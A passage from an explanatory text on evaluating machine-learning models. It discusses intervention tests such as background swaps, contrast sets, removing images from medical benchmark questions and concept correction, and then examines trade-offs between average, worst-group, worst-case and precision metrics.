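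These high AUCs depend on judging each patient by their highest risk score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the updated model had an AUC of 0.86 by this method, but 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately. The lower figure is closer to the model's accuracy for a doctor looking at a single score.

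The new model was also sending alerts during Wong and colleagues' study, so they measured its accuracy while it was in use. Their definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, which they identified from orders for antibiotics and a culture. An alert that prompts a doctor to place these orders could therefore help make the alert's prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the model was introduced, which suggests any such effect was small.

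Leaving out later predictions tests whether a model gives doctors new information in time to use it. This is often a more practical question than how accurate the model would be if nobody received treatment, which the method doesn't measure. Some patients may avoid sepsis because they receive antibiotics early, and the study still counts them as cases without sepsis.

### Starting from decisions and outcomes

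Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that evaluators should start with the decisions a model will affect and the outcomes people want, rather than with its accuracy. They treat introducing a model as a policy change, to be judged like any other. They consider a high benchmark score only partial evidence that a system will do what its users want.

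In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a programme that used data to guide student advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A Wisconsin system that predicted which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect. A model can predict risk well and still direct help to the wrong people. In a US programme for unemployed workers, the predicted length of unemployment was not generally related to how much the services helped.

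However, some decisions need only a good prediction. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so the forecast is equally accurate whatever the person decides, and the benefit of staying dry is already known. Ordinary accuracy is the right measure here, and a trial would add nothing.

Even when decisions change the outcome, accuracy is worth measuring separately because doing so is much quicker and cheaper than running a trial and can rule out a bad model before it affects anybody. It also helps explain a trial's result, because even a perfect model has no effect if people ignore it, while a poor one might help by making them more careful or consistent. In one large pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and they mostly ignored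 it. Comparing jobseekers' outcomes could show whether giving caseworkers the tool had helped, but not whether its recommendations were any good.

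## Accuracy after a chosen change to the input or the model

A hospital can't treat the same patient twice to see what would have happened otherwise, but a developer can run a model twice on the same photograph. The developer changes one thing on purpose, such as the background, holds the rest fixed, works out the correct answer for the new version and measures accuracy again. As with do(T = t), somebody sets the feature instead of merely observing it. If an edit e turns input x into e(x), and the correct answer is now yₑ, accuracy after the edit is

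Accₑ(f) = Pr[f(e(x)) = yₑ].

If the developer changes the model instead, the inputs and correct answers stay the same and an altered model f′ replaces f.

In an intervention test, the evaluator chooses the edit beforehand, whereas in a neighbourhood test the evaluator searches for one that causes an error. The edit may also change the correct answer, unlike in a neighbourhood test. An intervention isolates a cause better than a comparison of groups does. For example, photographs of cows on beaches may differ from photographs of cows in fields in lighting, distance and breed. Pasting the same cow onto both backgrounds removes those differences.

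How to read the result depends on what the edit removes:

| The edit removes | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue | The model depends on the cue | No sign that it does |
| Evidence needed for the answer | This is what should happen | The model answers from something else |

Counting changed answers adds information that total accuracy leaves out. If accuracy on 1,000 cases falls from 90% to 80%, the edit may have made 100 right answers wrong, or made 150 right answers wrong and corrected 50 others. In the second case, the model depends more on whatever was changed.

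### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. Software cut out the object in each image, and the researchers pasted it onto the background of another photograph. These are the results for two copies of the same network, ResNet-50, with different training data:

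| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background without the object | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The main objection to any test of this kind is that edits leave traces. A pasted fish has rough edges and the wrong lighting, so a drop in accuracy may only show that the model has never seen such pictures. The same-class images are a control for this. They have the same rough edges, but the background still fits the class. The effect of the background's class is therefore

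accuracy after the control edit − accuracy after the real edit,

which is 14.3 points for the first model and 6.0 for the second. Without the control, the models would have looked equally dependent on backgrounds, because they lost 20.7 and 19.9 points in total. Most of the second model's loss came from the pasting. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for its smaller dependence on backgrounds, its larger training set and its finer classes, and neither accounted for much of it.

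The control isn't perfect. A goldfish pasted into the open sea is on a "fish" background, but not one that suits a goldfish, so some of the accuracy loss we attribute to pasting may come from the model's dependence on the background. Evaluators can also use plain backgrounds, although a black rectangle may be just as unfamiliar to the model. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random noise. If accuracy drops on only one of the three, that replacement probably caused the drop, rather than the removal of the original background.

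The researchers also searched for harmful backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's. This result is more alarming than the 14.3 points because it covers the worst case, but it doesn't measure how much the model usually depends on backgrounds.

How much accuracy the model loses in use also depends on how often backgrounds are unrelated to the object. If that is true of 10% of users' photographs, the 14.3-point drop becomes about 1.4 points overall. Removing the model's dependence on backgrounds can lower accuracy by more than that. In a separate comparison on a smaller training set, training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on images with random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered it on the original images from 86.0% to 73.2%.

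### Contrast sets

Replacing a background doesn't change the correct answer, but the small edits in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) usually do. For example, changing "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency" makes "with" attach to "demanded" instead of "talks". A contrast set is a test case together with one or more edited versions like this. The edits cover ten language datasets. People who knew each dataset well, often its makers, wrote them by hand without checking which ones a model got wrong.

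Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. Suppose a program for analysing grammar always links "with" to the nearest noun. It gets one sentence of each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. The program that Gardner and colleagues tested scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones, and its consistency was 17.3%.

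Edited cases could simply be harder. To check, members of the research team answered at least 100 original questions and 100 edited ones on each of four datasets, leaving out any they had written themselves:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Arguments for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
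| Who or what a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Applying a passage to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On the film reviews, people did equally well on both versions, so difficulty doesn't explain the model's loss of nearly ten points. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. Harder questions may explain about half of the model's drop, but a hundred questions are too few to measure the human drop precisely.

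The models are old now, but contrast sets are still useful and fairly quick to make. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took between 17 and 50 hours. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) applies the idea to medical images by giving a model two captions that differ in one medical term and asking it to choose the correct one. But Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets, like other challenge sets, can reveal failures but can't rule them out.

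### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and altered one assumption in each, changing the task's rules instead of its content. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops. In arithmetic, they asked for sums in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 36 is 64 because 7 + 6 is one nine and four left over.

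GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 100% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. To check whether models were ignoring the instruction and still using base 10, Wu and colleagues asked them which number comes after a given one in base 9, a much easier question. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so it mostly understood the instruction. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was right only 47.5% of the time, so we can't tell whether its near-zero score on the base-9 sums came from poor arithmetic or from misunderstanding the task.

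GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8, higher than in base 9, probably because base 8 is common in computing and the model had seen more of it in training. Answer length is a weaker explanation for the drop from base 10 to base 9, since answers have even more digits on average in base 8.

GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 when it was given 16 worked examples and asked to reason step by step, compared with 99.9% in base 10, so the earlier result doesn't show that it was unable to add in base 9. The original drop measured how well its skill carried over without help, and most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. All of these results are from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. The easy question about the changed rule is worth copying because it distinguishes a model that misunderstood the task from one that understood it but failed.

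### Medical questions without the image

In these three kinds of test, a good model should stay accurate after the edit. If the edit removes something the model *needs*, a good model should get worse. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from multiple-choice questions in two medical benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA. They also tested 175 NEJM questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored as follows:

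| Questions | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA (1,141 questions) | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM (743 questions) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, image required (175 questions) | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, with all wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

The small drop on JAMA means that a high score there is weak evidence that a model can read medical images. Random guessing would give 20% on the 175 questions, so GPT-5 found clues in the text. In the last row, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with answers from other questions, and accuracy without the image fell to the level of guessing, even though the right answer was still listed. The original options must have helped the model pick the answer, perhaps because it had seen the questions online.

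GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the sensible response when the X-ray is missing, so evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as reliance on learned links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 did use the images, though. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question and be right on at most one, so its two accuracies would add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have been right on both versions of at least 35% of the questions.

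Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images or videos from six benchmarks and found that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for part of this. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its original accuracy. A stronger result came from a small language model that can't process images. After training only on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark, it beat both the leading models and radiologists on unseen questions from that benchmark. The text of those questions therefore predicts the answers, although this doesn't prove that the other models relied on it.

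How the evaluator removes the image also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if there were an image. Whatever the reason, the extra instruction is a second change to the input, and a test that includes it may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

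Asadi and colleagues then tried to clean the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a test with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The remaining questions probably include a larger share whose text points to a wrong answer, because all three models had got them wrong without the image. The cleaned score therefore understates how well the model reads images. Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

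A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it is given one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison of the two answers as a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. The accuracy gained from the image across a whole benchmark is more informative. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports gains from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas.

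A clinical system may have to work with omitted, contradictory or delayed information. *MedBench v5* (2026) lets evaluators switch on each of these problems separately to find out which ones lower a model's performance.

### Replacing the correct option

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 questions. According to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, accuracy fell by about 9% to 16% for the two least affected of six models, by over 25% for GPT-4o, and by nearly 40% for Llama 3.3 70B.

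A model that had only learned which answer goes with which question would fail this test, but a model confused by the new option might fail too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) finds that people and language models have similar trouble with such options. The option's wording also affects accuracy. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered maths questions where the last of five options was always correct. It scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above".

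A useful control replaces a *wrong* option with "none of the above". The right answer is still on the list, so any drop in accuracy comes from the phrase itself. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* tests the phrase both in place of the right answer and in place of a wrong one.

How often models choose "none of the above" also depends on the other options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose it at least 93% of the time when all the other options came from unrelated questions. When the others were the original wrong options, the rate was 79% to 88% on one dataset and 7% to 37% on another about court cases. The models can use the option, but they have trouble rejecting plausible wrong answers. Doctors need that skill too, but the original exam question didn't test it, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model got the original question right for bad reasons.

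### Correcting an intermediate concept

Developers can also intervene on the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) studies models that work in two stages. The first stage predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether an X-ray of a knee shows bone spurs. The second predicts the final answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. If an expert sees that a concept is wrong, they can correct it and run the second stage again:

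accuracy after correcting the concepts in S = Pr[g(ĉ, with the concepts in S set to their true values) = y],

where ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and g is the second stage.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 X-rays. An expert corrects one concept, which fixes nine of the 20 errors but makes two right answers wrong, so accuracy rises to 87%. That is the accuracy of the model and the expert together, and the model alone is still at 80%. The test also helps locate the errors. If ten answers are still wrong after the expert corrects every concept, the second stage is at fault in those cases, or the concepts don't contain enough information.

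On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the predicted severity from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulated expert always gave the true concepts from the dataset, so a real expert who makes mistakes would probably help less. Two models with similar accuracy on both the concepts and the final answer could benefit from correction by very different amounts, so developers have to measure accuracy after correction directly.

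Concept leakage is one reason that corrections can improve accuracy less than expected. Suppose the first stage outputs 0.62 for "bone spurs" on one X-ray and 0.58 on another, and the second stage has learned that this small difference goes with the patient's age. Replacing both numbers with 1 corrects the concept but removes the information about age. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty to limit such extra information, and accuracy then rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. Experts also have to decide which concepts to check first, and *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that there was no principled method for this.

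### Changing an internal feature

Most networks have no labelled concepts to correct, but researchers can switch off or replace part of a network's internal state to see whether an ability depends on it. In an invented example, a language model gets 90% of sums and 85% of history questions right. Switching off one internal feature lowers its score to 40% on sums and 84% on history. Switching off other features of similar size, chosen at random, leaves it at 88% on sums. The model therefore seems to use the first feature for arithmetic. If the history score had also fallen to 40%, the change might have damaged the whole network.

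Switching a feature off usually means setting it to zero, which may be as unnatural for the network as a badly edited image. If the feature normally lies between 4 and 6, later parts of the network have never received a zero. It's safer to replace the feature's value with the one the same network produces for a matching input without the cue.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this with image classifiers. They run a network on a photograph and on a copy with one cue removed, such as the water behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they replace the internal values at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish. Their measure is the share of the cue's effect that this undoes:

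W = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, W is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.4, W is 0.2.

In 86% to 93% of the cases studied, W fell to a low level and stayed there, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. By then the network had spread information about the water to other locations, so replacing the values at the original location no longer helped. The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, overstates this result, because the cue's influence persists after a late change inside the network, while the score without the cue comes from removing it from the picture. On Waterbirds, removing the background from the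 picture raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7% but lowered accuracy on birds with their usual backgrounds from 98.1% to 93.0%.

If accuracy stays the same after a feature is switched off at one layer, that is weak evidence that the original model doesn't use the feature. The information may have moved elsewhere by that layer, or the network may have a backup feature. For example, if either of two features is enough to recognise a bird, accuracy drops only when both are switched off, so testing them one at a time would miss that the model depends on them.

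## Where the metrics conflict

A high score on one of the four metrics doesn't guarantee a high score on any of the others. Suppose four classifiers look for pneumonia in chest X-rays from one hospital, and each is right on 95% of ordinary test images. Some of the images have a bold printed marker in one corner, which staff mostly add to scans of the sickest patients. The classifiers score as follows on four further tests:

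| Classifier | New hospital | Worst age group | Worst case over tiny pixel changes | Marker erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | **65%** | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| G | 93% | **55%** | 90% | 94% |
| H | 93% | 92% | **5%** | 94% |
| J | 93% | 92% | 90% | **60%** |

- **F** needs high contrast, and the new hospital's scanner produces much paler images. Tiny pixel changes can't imitate that, and the other tests use images from the familiar hospital.
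- **G** often misses pneumonia in children. They make up 2% of patients at both hospitals, so these errors lower its other scores by only about a point.
- **H** adds up thousands of faint features. An opponent can shift them all in the harmful direction, but real scans practically never do.
- **J** relies on the marker. Both hospitals use it in the same way for patients of every age, and it is too bold for tiny changes to hide.

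These results depend on how the evaluator sets up each test. If the list of groups included pneumonia patients without a marker, J would fail on that group too. However, neither worst-group accuracy nor worst-case neighbourhood accuracy can ever be higher than average accuracy on the same data.

A developer could still build a classifier that does well on all four tests. The harder problem is when improving one score lowers another.

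### Data on which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which average accuracy and worst-case neighbourhood accuracy can't both be close to 100%:

1. Pick a label y, either +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Create one strong feature that equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
3. Add d faint features, each from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 we can take η = 0.03, so the sign of a single faint feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

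The average of all the faint features has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, and a classifier that uses it is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An opponent who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each faint feature from ηy to −ηy, which lowers the accuracy of the faint features to 0.1%. The opponent can't reverse the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the opponent.

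No combination of the features avoids the problem. Suppose a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 99%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of those. In the rest of those cases, it has to follow the faint features against the strong one. The opponent takes a case where the strong feature is right and reverses the faint ones. The result looks like an ordinary case with the opposite label and a wrong strong feature, so the classifier gets it wrong at least 80% of the time. Its worst-case accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20%, or 19%.

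In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has a worst-case accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). For p = 95% the limits are:

| Ordinary accuracy | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible worst-case accuracy | 19% | 38% | 57% | 76% | 95% |

More training data wouldn't help, because the data distribution itself sets the limit. But in this case, giving up only about five points of ordinary accuracy raises worst-case accuracy from almost zero to 95%.

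Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy when they used the full training sets, but sometimes raised it when they used few training examples, especially on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

### Whether real images are like this

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are far enough apart for both accuracies to be high. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1:

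| Images | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Distances between training images were similar, once the researchers had set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is perfect. When an opponent moves an image by less than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still gets it right. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.11, more than three times the usual ε.

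This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because the classes in their theorem overlap. The strong feature sometimes points to the wrong label, and a bell curve has no outer limit, so the same input can occur with either label. The dispute is about which description fits real images, and the measurements on these datasets support Yang and colleagues' description.

However, Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier requires every image that could belong to each class. A real classifier has only a sample, and the gap between classes doesn't determine which class a new image belongs to. For example, a new photograph of a frog might be 0.25 from the nearest frog in the training set and 0.22 from the nearest dog. They acknowledge that their measurements don't prove perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, though they expect rare close pairs of images from different classes to matter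 little.

The paper's own training runs on CIFAR-10 still showed a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Standard training gave 93.8% accuracy on the original test images and 0% on versions altered by a 10-step search for changes that cause errors, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. On its training images, the adversarially trained network scored 99.8% on the originals and 93.5% on the altered versions, so it was both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much less so on new ones.

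Yang and colleagues argue that better training methods could close this gap. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed, and one method gained ordinary accuracy but lost some robustness. On MNIST there was no trade-off, since the best robust network matched standard training on ordinary digits (99.6% against 99.5%) and did much better on altered ones (98.7% against 86.0%).

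### Results since 2025

Recent theory suggests that robustness can in principle reduce accuracy only slightly, but that it is hard to learn from limited data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the most accurate one. If the classifier can take any shape and the data meet certain smoothness conditions, the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to ε, or to √ε if the accurate boundary has corners. They describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as being about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the strong feature in that theorem takes only two values, which breaks the smoothness conditions.

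The theorem's finite-data version assumes that the number of examples grows like (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of input values and C is more than 1.5. For CIFAR-10 images and the usual ε, that is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ examples, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for photographs.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, found that for some sizes of permitted input change, no method can reduce both ordinary and worst-case error at the best possible rate. In one of their examples, the permitted change shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. The best achievable worst-case error, measured above the unavoidable minimum for unaltered inputs, is then of order n^(−3/8). If the method must also learn ordinary classification at the best rate, this becomes n^(−1/3). Both errors approach zero, and with a million examples they differ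 by a factor of about 1.8, ignoring constants. The theory doesn't give the size of the difference for a particular neural network.

In practice, most robust models still lose some ordinary accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, only two robust models had higher ordinary accuracy than their standard counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a more recent paper on models that handle both images and text, still describes making such models robust efficiently, without losing ordinary accuracy, as an open problem.

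The loss in ordinary accuracy can be small, though. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training from the start on a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, was right on 74.8% of ordinary ImageNet images and 60.0% of adversarially altered ones, while OpenAI's original CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on different data, so the 1.8-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. ΔCLIP did better than CLIP on sketches (68.3% against 61.0%) but much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs (46.1% against 77.5%). The training data may explain much of the ImageNet-A gap, because another non-robust CLIP model trained on different data scored only 46.5%.

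Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often someone attacks the model. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will see many more ordinary street signs than altered ones. With their CIFAR-10 figures, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if opponents alter more than about 19% of inputs. With the best RobustBench model and the standard one, the break-even point is about 1.5%. Those two models also differ in size and training data, but a developer choosing between them today would have reason to prefer the robust one at an attack rate far below 19%.

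### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Metrics for subpopulations can also conflict with one another. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using 20 training methods. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of accuracy across groups, but lower worst-case precision. Precision is how often a model is correct when it gives a particular answer, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision among those the evaluator compares.

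For example, suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a risk score, and 50 of them are sick. The hospital can label patients as sick above a high threshold or a low one:

| | High threshold: labelled sick | High threshold: labelled healthy | Low threshold: labelled sick | Low threshold: labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sick patients | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| 950 healthy patients | 19 | 931 | 95 | 855 |

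If we treat the sick and the healthy as two groups, the scores are:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.1% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 79% | 90% |
| Worst-case precision | 61% (30 of 49) | 32% (45 of 140) |

We calculate a group's accuracy along a row of the first table, so the number of healthy patients doesn't affect accuracy on sick patients. We calculate precision down a column, which includes both groups. If healthy patients outnumber sick ones by more than ten to one, mislabelling 10% of the healthy patients produces more false alarms than there are sick patients.

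Many methods that raise worst-group accuracy probably have a similar effect to lowering the threshold. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, showing the model the rarer label more often in training raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%. Such training usually makes a model predict the rarer label more readily.

The trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision is unavoidable only when the developer changes nothing but the threshold, so Yang and colleagues go too far in calling it fundamental. A better model could find 45 of the 50 sick patients with only 19 false alarms, which would raise worst-group accuracy to 90% and precision to 70%. In the example, the lower threshold finds 15 more sick patients and causes 76 more false alarms, about five for each extra patient found. That is worthwhile if a positive result leads to a second scan, but probably not if it leads to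 surgery.

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the proportions of the groups in the training data and found that adjusted and worst-group accuracy improved together, with no explicit trade-off. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% when they collected data to raise adjusted accuracy and 84.3% when they collected data to raise worst-group accuracy, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

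Both studies therefore found the same relationship between adjusted and worst-group accuracy. The earlier study's conflict was with precision, which the no-trade-off claim doesn't cover. The size of that conflict also depends on the mix of patients. With 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, lowering the threshold would reduce precision only from 97% to 90%. Pan and colleagues assume balanced test data, where any conflict with precision would be much milder.

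Average and worst-group accuracy can also favour different versions of the same model. Yang and colleagues used six datasets to test rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping when average accuracy was highest left worst-group accuracy a mean of 15 points below the best available. Stopping when accuracy on the worst *label* was highest reduced that gap to 1.8 points, even though this rule doesn't require the groups to be recorded.

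### Robust training and gaps between classes

Training for worst-case neighbourhood accuracy can make a model's performance less even across classes. According to the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022), Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training can produce large differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data. The survey also describes a study that found such differences between classes, specifically in adversarially trained models. Adjusting class weights during training to correct these differences lowered overall performance.

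An invented example shows how the metrics can conflict. A classifier scores each image and labels it "truck" if the score is above a boundary and "cat" if it is below. The scores of 100 trucks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of 100 cats between −4 and 0. An opponent can move any score by up to 0.2.

| | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, trucks | 100% | 100% |
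| Ordinary accuracy, cats | 100% | 95% |
| Worst-case accuracy, trucks | 80% | 100% |
| Worst-case accuracy, cats | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-case accuracy, all | 87.5% | 95% |

The trucks are packed more closely together, so more of them lie within reach of the boundary. Moving the boundary into the sparser cat class protects 20 trucks and exposes five more cats. This gives the highest possible worst-case accuracy, but the classifier now makes mistakes on ordinary cats, when before it made none on ordinary inputs from either class. The difference between the classes in worst-case accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 10. An evaluator therefore has to compare the classes on both ordinary and worst-case accuracy to see which class gains and which loses.

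### The cost of dropping a spurious cue

A model that ignores a spurious cue is safer when the cue fails but loses useful information when the cue holds. We can calculate the size of both effects with the formula that Pan and colleagues use for group accuracy. Suppose a bird and its background are equally clear features, and each alone would predict its own category 92.1% of the time.

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
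|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores the background | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Model that uses both equally | 97.7% | 50% |

If 95% of birds appear against their usual background, the model that uses both features has an average accuracy of 95.3%, about three points higher than the other model's, but its worst-group accuracy is 42 points lower. Pasting the birds onto random backgrounds, half of which are the usual kind, lowers its accuracy to 73.9% and leaves the other model's at 92.1%.

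The model that uses the background has higher average accuracy when birds appear against their usual background more than about 88% of the time. A developer who is sure this condition will hold and cares only about average accuracy has a good reason to keep the cue. This isn't the right choice for every use, because the errors fall almost entirely on birds in unusual places.

### Three rules for choosing a model

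When no available model is best on every metric, developers need a rule. They could choose the highest average, choose the highest worst-group accuracy, or require a minimum for every group and then choose the highest average among the models that meet it. For models A and B, the command recognisers, the rules give different answers:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest average | A |
| Highest worst-group accuracy | B |
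| Minimum of 60%, then highest average | A |
| Minimum of 80%, then highest average | B |
| Minimum of 95%, then highest average | Neither |

**Maximising the average** counts every correct answer equally for every user. Out of 10,000 commands, A gets 360 more right than B for speakers with the common accent and 260 fewer for speakers with the rare one, a net gain of 100. Someone who knew how common each accent is, but not which one they would have, would expect slightly fewer errors with A. The main objection is that the same people suffer the errors every day. Someone whose commands fail a third of the time will probably stop using the product, and other users' small gains don't make up for that.

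**Raising the worst-off group** deals with this objection. Switching from model A to model B raises failures per hundred commands from four to eight for speakers with the common accent, and lowers them from 34 to eight for speakers with the rare accent. But the rule gives no weight to anyone outside the worst group. Under this rule, a model that is right on 67% of common-accent commands and 66.1% of rare ones ranks above model A, even though it is 29 points less accurate for 90% of speakers and only 0.1 points more accurate for the other 10%.

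**Requiring a minimum** avoids both extremes, and it suits products that are useless or dangerous below a certain accuracy. But the number is hard to choose. A minimum of 65% selects A and one of 67% selects B, and it is hard to justify a choice that depends on two points. The rule also gives developers no reason to help a group that is already just above the minimum, and a model may be unable to reach the minimum for some groups because their outcomes are hard to predict. Sampling error can also make it uncertain whether a model meets the minimum. B's 92% on 1,000 rare-accent recordings has a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 90.3%, so we can be fairly confident that B meets a minimum of 90% but not one of 91%.

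A minimum seems the most sensible of the three rules for most products, provided the developers set the number before they see the scores and can justify it by what happens to users who fall below it. They can use the same rule for other conflicts. For an image filter, for example, they could require 70% worst-case accuracy and then choose the model with the best ordinary accuracy among the models that pass.

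### The levelling-down objection

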